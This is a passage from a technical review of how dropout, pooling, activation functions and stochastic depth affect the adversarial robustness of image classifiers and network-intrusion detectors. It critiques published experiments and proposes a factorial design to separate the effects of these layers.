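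Early in training, with learning rate $\eta$, dropout improves accuracy only if

$$\sigma^2>M\Big(\frac{2}{(4K-1)\,\eta}-\frac13\Big)$$

For $K$ = 2 and $M$ = 1, the noise variance has to exceed 2.52 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 0.24 at a learning rate of 0.5. (The noise-free labels have a variance of 1/3.) At a learning rate of 1, the best drop probability is 9% with noise-free labels and 66% when $\sigma$ is 1. But if the learning rate is also optimized, using no dropout works best, at least at this early stage.

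Later in training, too much dropout can keep the student network's units from specialising in different parts of the task. Little or no dropout gives the most accurate networks when the labels have little noise, but heavier dropout is better when they are very noisy, even if the units never specialise.

The theory assumes that the network trains on a new example at every step, so the network can't memorise a limited training set, which is the problem dropout was meant to solve. The theory may therefore understate how much dropout helps on a dataset like CIFAR-10. It also covers only error on clean inputs, so the drop probability it gives as best may not be best for robustness.

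### Dropout and attacks after ordinary training

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that general regularisation methods such as dropout do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their main evidence was the maxout network trained with dropout, which FGSM still fooled on most MNIST images. This shows that dropout is not enough to make a network robust. They did not report results for the same network without dropout, so the experiment does not show whether dropout makes any difference.

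"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested an ensemble of twelve maxout networks. The test is relevant to dropout because each dropout mask selects a different subnetwork, and the finished network approximates their average. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. Averaging gave little protection even in the second case, which fits the evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Dropout's subnetworks share weights, so they should be even more alike than the networks in the ensemble, and averaging them is unlikely to help more.

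Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST images with different drop probabilities and attacked it with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3. Dropout did not noticeably improve robust accuracy, whether they used it only after the fully connected layers or after every activation. But a modest benefit would be hard to see at that budget, because a normally trained network without the added dropout kept only 0.01% accuracy. A smaller budget would have been a better test. Dhillon and colleagues, who used FGSM, also found that training with dropout made little difference.

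### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, dropout has to address a different problem, which is that robust accuracy declines when training runs too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training.

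Dropout reduces overfitting in ordinary training, so it might also help in adversarial training. Lin gives some reason to expect this, arguing that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns too strongly. But a smaller gap between training and test accuracy does not guarantee better robustness. In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, Swish narrowed that gap without raising robust accuracy on test images.

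A fair test of dropout would compare it with stopping training at the best epoch. In Rice and colleagues' example, a method that only prevented the later decline would score about eight points higher than the final network but no higher than the network from the best epoch. It isn't clear whether ordinary dropout can do better than early stopping.

### Scheduled dropout in single-step adversarial training

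The evidence is stronger for single-step adversarial training, where a network can suddenly lose its robustness to iterative attacks. Vivek and Babu tracked this loss of robustness with the ratio

$$R_\varepsilon=\frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on the same images without the attack}}$$

An attack that works should keep this ratio above 1. For a small network trained on MNIST with FGSM, the ratio rose at first but fell below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, the perturbations made the images easier to classify, so the network no longer learned from useful adversarial examples. With PGD training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

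Vivek and Babu also measured the loss on validation images attacked using a separate, normally trained network. This loss began to rise just as the ratio began to fall. The network was getting worse at handling perturbations made for another model while it learned to defeat the training attack. They concluded that it was overfitting to single-step perturbations.

Adding dropout only after the fully connected layers did not solve the problem. Adding it after every activation improved robust accuracy considerably, and a drop probability of 0.4 gave the best results. Higher probabilities lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

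Because the best value depends on the network, Vivek and Babu started with a high drop probability and lowered it steadily to zero. At step $t$ of $T$, the probability was

$$p_t=\max\Big(0,\;p_0\Big(1-\frac{t}{rT}\Big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, $p_0$ and $r$ were both 0.5 and training lasted 100 epochs. The drop probability was therefore 50% at the start, 25% at epoch 25 and zero from epoch 50 onwards. The table gives results for a wide ResNet at a budget of 8/255. PGD ran for seven steps.

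| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.03% | 104 |
| Single-step | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 159 |
| Single-step, scheduled dropout | 82.01% | 51.99% | 45.66% | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70% | 53.96% | 47.23% | 820 |

Without dropout, the single-step network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but it had almost no robustness to PGD. Adding scheduled dropout raised robust accuracy by more than 45 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12. Robust accuracy was then within 1.6 points of PGD training, and each epoch took less than a quarter of the time. The scheduled-dropout figures are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.26 points under PGD. The other rows have no reported spread, so the 1.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

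The result passes several checks for gradient masking. The network with scheduled dropout kept about 78% accuracy against FGSM images made on another network and less against FGSM images made on itself, as expected when gradients are not masked. The network without dropout showed the opposite pattern, with 98.54% accuracy against images made on itself and 78.70% against images made on the other network. Adding PGD steps barely lowered the robust accuracy of the scheduled-dropout network, and large perturbations reduced it to zero. Vivek and Babu did not use AutoAttack, which would probably give a lower figure, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network.

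The difference between scheduled dropout and PGD training was larger in other tests. Robust accuracy on MNIST was 88.51% with scheduled dropout and 92.08% with PGD training. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it was 69.51% with scheduled dropout and 75.18% with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation, found perturbations with an average length of 0.71 for the scheduled-dropout network and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one.

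Dropout seems to have worked here by keeping the training attack effective. Putting it after every activation did little for the robustness of a network trained on clean images, and the final CIFAR-10 network had trained for 50 epochs without any dropout. The robustness therefore came from adversarial training, and dropout kept the network from learning to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. Dropout usually raises clean accuracy, but it lowered it here because the single-step network without dropout had stopped learning from effective adversarial examples, which made it so accurate on clean images.

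### Skipping whole blocks

Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, tried to use stochastic depth to make a network less sensitive to perturbations. They used a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others, instead of relying on convolutions. Of its 12 blocks, the later ones had a higher probability of being skipped:

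$$p(l)=1-\kappa^{\,l/12}$$

They compared this schedule ($\kappa$ = 0.7) with one that raised the probability linearly to 10%. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column shows the lower of the two figures they report for the attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 91.00% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
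| Straight-line schedule | 89.27% | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| New schedule | 90.88% | 33.1% | 31.1% |

The new schedule raised accuracy under the AutoAttack components by about 2.6 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The straight-line schedule lowered robust accuracy by more than four points, although Nayal and colleagues write that it improved robustness. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether either difference is real.

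The theory doesn't explain the gain. Nayal and colleagues wanted to limit the network's expected Lipschitz constant, but their derivation swaps the probabilities of keeping and skipping a block. If a block has a constant of 2 and training skips it 10% of the time, its expected constant is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, while their formula gives 1.1. Even a correct bound would apply to the random networks used in training, not to the full network at test time. In their measurements, the average change in output per unit of input change was higher with the new schedule (0.0119) than without skipping (0.0111).

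The experiment itself also has problems. Nayal and colleagues describe no adversarial training, yet the network without skipping kept 28.5% accuracy at 8/255, where ordinarily trained convolutional networks usually keep almost none. The new schedule cut the reported computation per image by 75%, although its formula implies skipping only about 17% of blocks on average, and the skip rates quoted in the paper are lower still. If blocks were being skipped during the test, the attack's gradients would have been random, as they are when dropout stays on. The experiment would need to be repeated on a convolutional network, with all blocks active during the test and several training runs, before it could count as evidence that stochastic depth improves robustness.

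## Experiments that vary several of these layers at once

The experiments described so far mostly changed one kind of layer at a time. Their results can mislead if the effect of one layer depends on another. For instance, a network without activations computes a linear function if it uses average pooling, but not if it uses max pooling. To detect such interactions, researchers have to train a network for every combination of the layers, which is called a factorial design. The clearest example for convolutional networks covers only pooling and dropout.

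### Pooling and dropout in small networks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, proposed a way to estimate robustness without running an attack. To test it on networks that differed in robustness, they trained a small convolutional network with and without pooling and with and without dropout, on three datasets, and attacked each version with ℓ∞ PGD.

| Dataset | Pooling | Clean, dropout | Attack success, dropout | Clean, no dropout | Attack success, no dropout |
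|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 61.51% | 94.32% | 57.39% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 60.40% | 94.37% | 55.68% | 96.02% |
| MNIST | Yes | 99.29% | 92.50% | 99.18% | 78.32% |
| MNIST | No | 97.05% | 96.93% | 98.92% | 96.70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 91.05% | 96.70% | 91.78% | 93.88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 91.76% | 99.34% | 90.95% | 98.10% |

Subtracting one network's attack success rate from another's gives the effect of each removal, in percentage points.

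| Dataset | Pooling removed, with dropout | Pooling removed, without dropout | Dropout removed, with pooling | Dropout removed, without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.05 | +2.04 | −0.34 | +1.65 |
| MNIST | +4.43 | +18.38 | −14.18 | −0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +2.64 | +4.22 | −2.82 | −1.24 |

Removing pooling made the attack more successful in all six comparisons. If removing pooling had no effect, all six differences would point the same way about once in 32 experiments. Removing dropout made the attack less successful in five of the six comparisons, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five.

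The effect sizes depend heavily on one network, the MNIST network with pooling and without dropout, which is part of both the 18.4-point and the 14.2-point difference. Without those two comparisons, the average rise from removing pooling shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.7, and the average fall from removing dropout from 2.9 points to 0.6.

On all three datasets, removing pooling raised attack success by more percentage points when the network had no dropout. But when nearly every attack succeeds, the size of the interaction depends on whether we compare percentage-point changes or ratios. On Fashion-MNIST, removing pooling had a larger relative effect in the network with dropout, where it cut the share of failed attacks by a factor of five, from 3.30% to 0.66%. Without dropout, it cut the share by a factor of about three, from 6.12% to 1.90%.

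On CIFAR-10, removing dropout also lowered clean accuracy, by 4.1 points in the network with pooling and 4.7 points in the one without pooling. Chen and colleagues don't say which images they counted when calculating their attack success rate. If they counted only images that the network had classified correctly, removing dropout changed the pooling network's robust accuracy from 3.49% to 3.45%, so it did not make that network more robust even though attack success fell slightly.

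Eleven of the twelve networks failed on more than 92% of attacked images, which leaves little room for differences between them. If the attacks used all 10,000 test images, the smallest difference, 0.05 percentage points, amounts to five images. The choice of test images alone would give such a difference a standard error of about 0.3 points. Variation between training runs, which Chen and colleagues don't report, would add to this error.

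### Whether the attack worked equally well

The largest effect in the experiment may be partly due to a failure of the attack. On MNIST, PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 failed in more than a fifth of its attacks on the network with pooling and no dropout. By contrast, Vivek and Babu's normally trained convolutional network kept almost no accuracy under 40-step PGD at the same budget.

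Dropout discourages a network from relying on a few large contributions, so a network trained without it may be more confident. High confidence can make the loss gradient round to zero, so removing dropout could have weakened the attack without making the network harder to fool. Running AutoAttack on the same network would help show whether this happened.

Chen and colleagues' own measure gives some support to their results because it uses no gradients. It adds the spread of two classes around their centres in the network's feature space and subtracts the distance between the centres. On each dataset, it ranked the four networks in the same order as PGD did. But well-separated classes can also make a network confident, so the measure could still favour networks whose gradients vanish. It also doesn't measure how far a small change in the pixels can move an image in feature space.

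The CIFAR-10 attack is harder to interpret because its budget was 1.0 and its step size was 2. Wherever a pixel started within the budget, each step moved it to the limit or past it, in which case PGD brought it back to the limit. The attack could therefore only switch each pixel between the largest allowed increase and decrease, and could not follow the gradient in small steps.

Chen and colleagues don't give the pixel scale either. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 would let an attacker turn any image into any other. Yet their ℓ∞ attack succeeded only 38.54% of the time against a ResNet-101, so either the pixels had a wider range or the attack worked badly.

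### Network size as an explanation

Removing pooling can also make a network larger, because the next layer receives more values. Chen and colleagues don't report the layer sizes or the type of pooling. Xu and colleagues found that grid size can itself affect robustness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grid size from that of pooling.

Chen and colleagues think the network is more robust without dropout because it has more neurons and a more complicated structure. But a network trained with dropout still uses all its neurons at test time. The explanation could still apply to training, when dropout leaves fewer neurons active at each step.

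Their tests of fully connected MNIST networks give it some support. With two layers, attack success fell from 99.98% with 100 neurons to 98.24% with 2,000 and 87.26% with 4,000. Going from two to five layers lowered it further, to 74.89%. If removing dropout were like doubling the number of neurons, it could lower attack success by around ten points in a wide network.

The convolutional results don't fit this explanation well, though. On CIFAR-10 without pooling, removing dropout made the attack more successful. Removing pooling made the attack more successful on every dataset, even though this gives the next layer a larger grid and often more weights. For the explanation to hold, there would have to be a reason why extra capacity helps in one case and not in the other.

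### Changing one setting at a time

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, covered more settings but changed only one at a time. Their baseline was a LeNet with max pooling, trained on MNIST. They trained every version to at least 98% accuracy and discarded any that could not reach it.

They then took one typical image of each digit and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network classify it as each of the other digits. A larger average distance means the network is harder to fool. Unlike a success rate, this average can still differ between networks when nearly every attack succeeds.

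They also trained 100 copies of the baseline to see how much the average distance varied by chance. The standard deviation was only 0.03. The last column of the table divides each difference from the baseline by this standard deviation.

| Change to the baseline | Average distance | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | – |
| Tanh instead of ReLU | 2.14 | −5 |
| No activation | 1.91 | −12 |
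| 50% dropout on the input pixels | 2.63 | +12 |
| 4×4 instead of 2×2 pooling | 1.92 | −12 |
| 6×6 instead of 2×2 pooling | 1.84 | −15 |
| Stride of 2 instead of 1 | 1.60 | −23 |
| RMSProp instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.98 | −10 |

Removing the activations made the network only about a sixth easier to fool. The network still reached 98% accuracy, while the version of LeNet-5 in an earlier section with average pooling and no activations reached 92.22%. Max pooling probably explains most of the difference. The accuracy lost by removing activations therefore seems to depend on the type of pooling, although neither experiment tested both types.

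Larger pooling windows and a larger stride also made the network easier to fool. Both leave a coarser grid, so this fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a finer grid can help. It is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that attacks succeeded more often when they removed pooling, because Burkard and Lagesse tried windows from 2×2 to 6×6 but never removed pooling.

The two MNIST experiments gave opposite results for dropout. In one, dropout on the input pixels increased the distance steadily, from 2.37 at 10% to 2.63 at 50%, and small amounts on the fully connected layer also increased it slightly. In the other, by Chen and colleagues, dropout made the attack more successful. They don't report where they placed it or how many values it dropped, so the difference could come from the placement, the amount or the attack.

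Burkard and Lagesse also combined the settings that had done best. The combined network had an average distance of 2.58, compared with 2.57 for 40% input dropout alone. This isn't much of a test of whether gains add up, because the activation, pooling and stride were the same as in the baseline, and the larger kernel had shown no benefit on its own. Burkard and Lagesse describe the effect of changing several settings together as an open question.

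### Networks that detect intrusions

In a much larger experiment, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect malicious internet traffic. The configurations varied in the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of input features (12 to 123), the activation function (ReLU, tanh or ELU) and dropout during training (50% or none). The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM (another name for I-FGSM).

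These networks were fully connected, and their inputs were traffic records rather than images. The features measure different things and have no spatial arrangement, so the experiment has no bearing on pooling. Its results for activations and dropout may not apply to convolutional networks either.

In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, dropout made only a marginal difference to attack success, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. But they averaged over different feature counts, budgets and attacks, so the intervals also reflect those differences. If attack success without dropout were 20% in one setting and 80% in another, and dropout raised it to 22% and 82%, the averages of 50% and 52% would have wide, overlapping intervals even though dropout had the same effect both times. Comparing matched pairs of networks with and without dropout would show a small effect more clearly.

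ReLU networks had the lowest attack success at every depth. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking, because a ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative. If they are right, the low success rate is a reason to distrust the attacks. A gradient-free attack could have tested this explanation, but they didn't use one.

They recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. Without adversarial training, attacks with a budget of 0.5 succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for adversarially trained networks with four or five hidden layers and all the features. The networks differ in depth, features and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. It would have been useful to test a shallow network with 30 features and adversarial training as well.

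The effect of depth varies between studies. Deeper networks were easier to fool in the intrusion-detection experiment but harder to fool in Chen and colleagues' MNIST tests. Burkard and Lagesse found no significant effect from adding fully connected layers. Changing one part of a network may not have the same effect across datasets and attacks.

### Assigning vulnerability to individual layers

Instead of removing layers, researchers can take a trained network and ask where it becomes vulnerable. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, treat the first few layers as a fixed function $f$. They take two images $u$ and $v$ from different classes and look for the smallest budget that lets an attacker give both the same output from $f$:

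$$\varepsilon_f(u,v)=\min_{f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v)}\max\big(\|\tilde u-u\|,\;\|\tilde v-v\|\big)$$

Here $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$ are the altered images. Once their outputs are identical, no later layer can distinguish them, so any classifier that always gives a definite answer must misclassify at least one.

For example, suppose two images have two pixels each, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Without pooling, the smallest ℓ2 budget that lets an attacker make them identical is 0.45, which moves both to (0.5, 0.3). If $f$ averages the pixels, the attacker only has to bring both averages to 0.4, which takes a budget of 0.14. If $f$ takes the maximum, a budget of 0.20 is enough to bring both maxima to 0.7. Both budgets are smaller because pooling discards information that helps separate the images.

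ReLU can also discard information, since it turns both −1 and −2 into 0. On two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found that linear layers with fewer outputs than inputs and the information lost in ReLUs could each make networks significantly less robust. For networks with ReLUs, their search may miss the smallest budget that allows a collision, but every collision it finds is real, so the resulting lower limit on a classifier's loss is valid, though the true limit may be higher.

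The method concerns the best possible classifier on top of the fixed layers, not the one that training finds. If the layers before pooling stay the same, removing pooling can't make this ideal classifier worse, because later layers could still do the pooling. But Chen and colleagues' retrained networks became easier to attack without pooling. Because dropout does nothing at test time, the method can't attribute any vulnerability to it, even if dropout changed what all the other layers learned.

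The original method also assigns no blame to a layer that gives every input a different output, even if the layer magnifies tiny changes a thousandfold, because a later layer could undo the magnification. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that this makes the method uninformative for most convolutional networks, whose intermediate layers usually have far more values than the image. They add a random linear projection that reduces the number of values before looking for collisions. This gives information about the quality of large intermediate representations, but the result is no longer a limit on what the full network could do.

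In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on clean or adversarial images. They found that vulnerability was associated with the early layers and that retraining only the later layers was not enough to make the networks robust. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* also used partial adversarial training and found that all layers contributed to robustness, but the earlier ones contributed more.

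*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* seems to conflict with this, finding that in ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the early and intermediate representations of attacked images still largely matched the original class. The findings are compatible if a perturbation enters through the early layers but changes the predicted class only near the end. These experiments locate vulnerability by depth. The early part of a network can contain convolutions, activations and pooling, so retraining it doesn't show which kind of layer was responsible.

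### A factorial experiment that would separate the layers

A better experiment would train the same convolutional network with every combination of three choices:

- ReLU or no activation
- max pooling, average pooling or subsampling
- dropout or no dropout

All three ways of shrinking the grid should produce the same size, so that the twelve versions have the same number of weights. Additional networks that keep the full grid would measure the effect of size separately. Four of the twelve versions have no activations or max pooling, so they are linear and should have much lower clean accuracy. The two with max pooling but no activations would show how much max pooling can make up for the missing ReLUs.

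Each version needs both ordinary and adversarial training, which makes 24 settings. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each setting, because the learning rate changed the ranking of the activations in Dang and colleagues' comparison. Dropout should be off during testing.

The interaction between pooling and dropout is the effect of removing pooling without dropout, minus its effect with dropout:

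$$I=(R_{00}-R_{10})-(R_{01}-R_{11})$$

$R$ is robust accuracy. The first subscript is 1 if the network has pooling, and the second is 1 if it has dropout. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ across training runs, and each setting has $n$ runs, the standard error of $I$ is $2s/\sqrt n$.

Vivek and Babu's scheduled-dropout networks had a standard deviation of 1.26 points under PGD. With a similar spread and one run per setting, the standard error of an interaction would be 2.5 points, which is larger than the interactions of 2.0 and 1.6 points in Chen and colleagues' attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Seven runs per setting would reduce the standard error to just under one point, enough to detect most interactions of three points or more. An experiment with 24 settings would then require training 168 networks, which is feasible if they are small.

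These experiments should use AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at several perturbation budgets, and run the usual checks for gradient masking. At least one budget should be small enough that the ordinarily trained network still classifies about half the attacked images correctly, which leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall when the layers change. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that testing several architectural components under AutoAttack is practical. Its best network reached 61.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 60.07% for an earlier network with almost twice as many weights.
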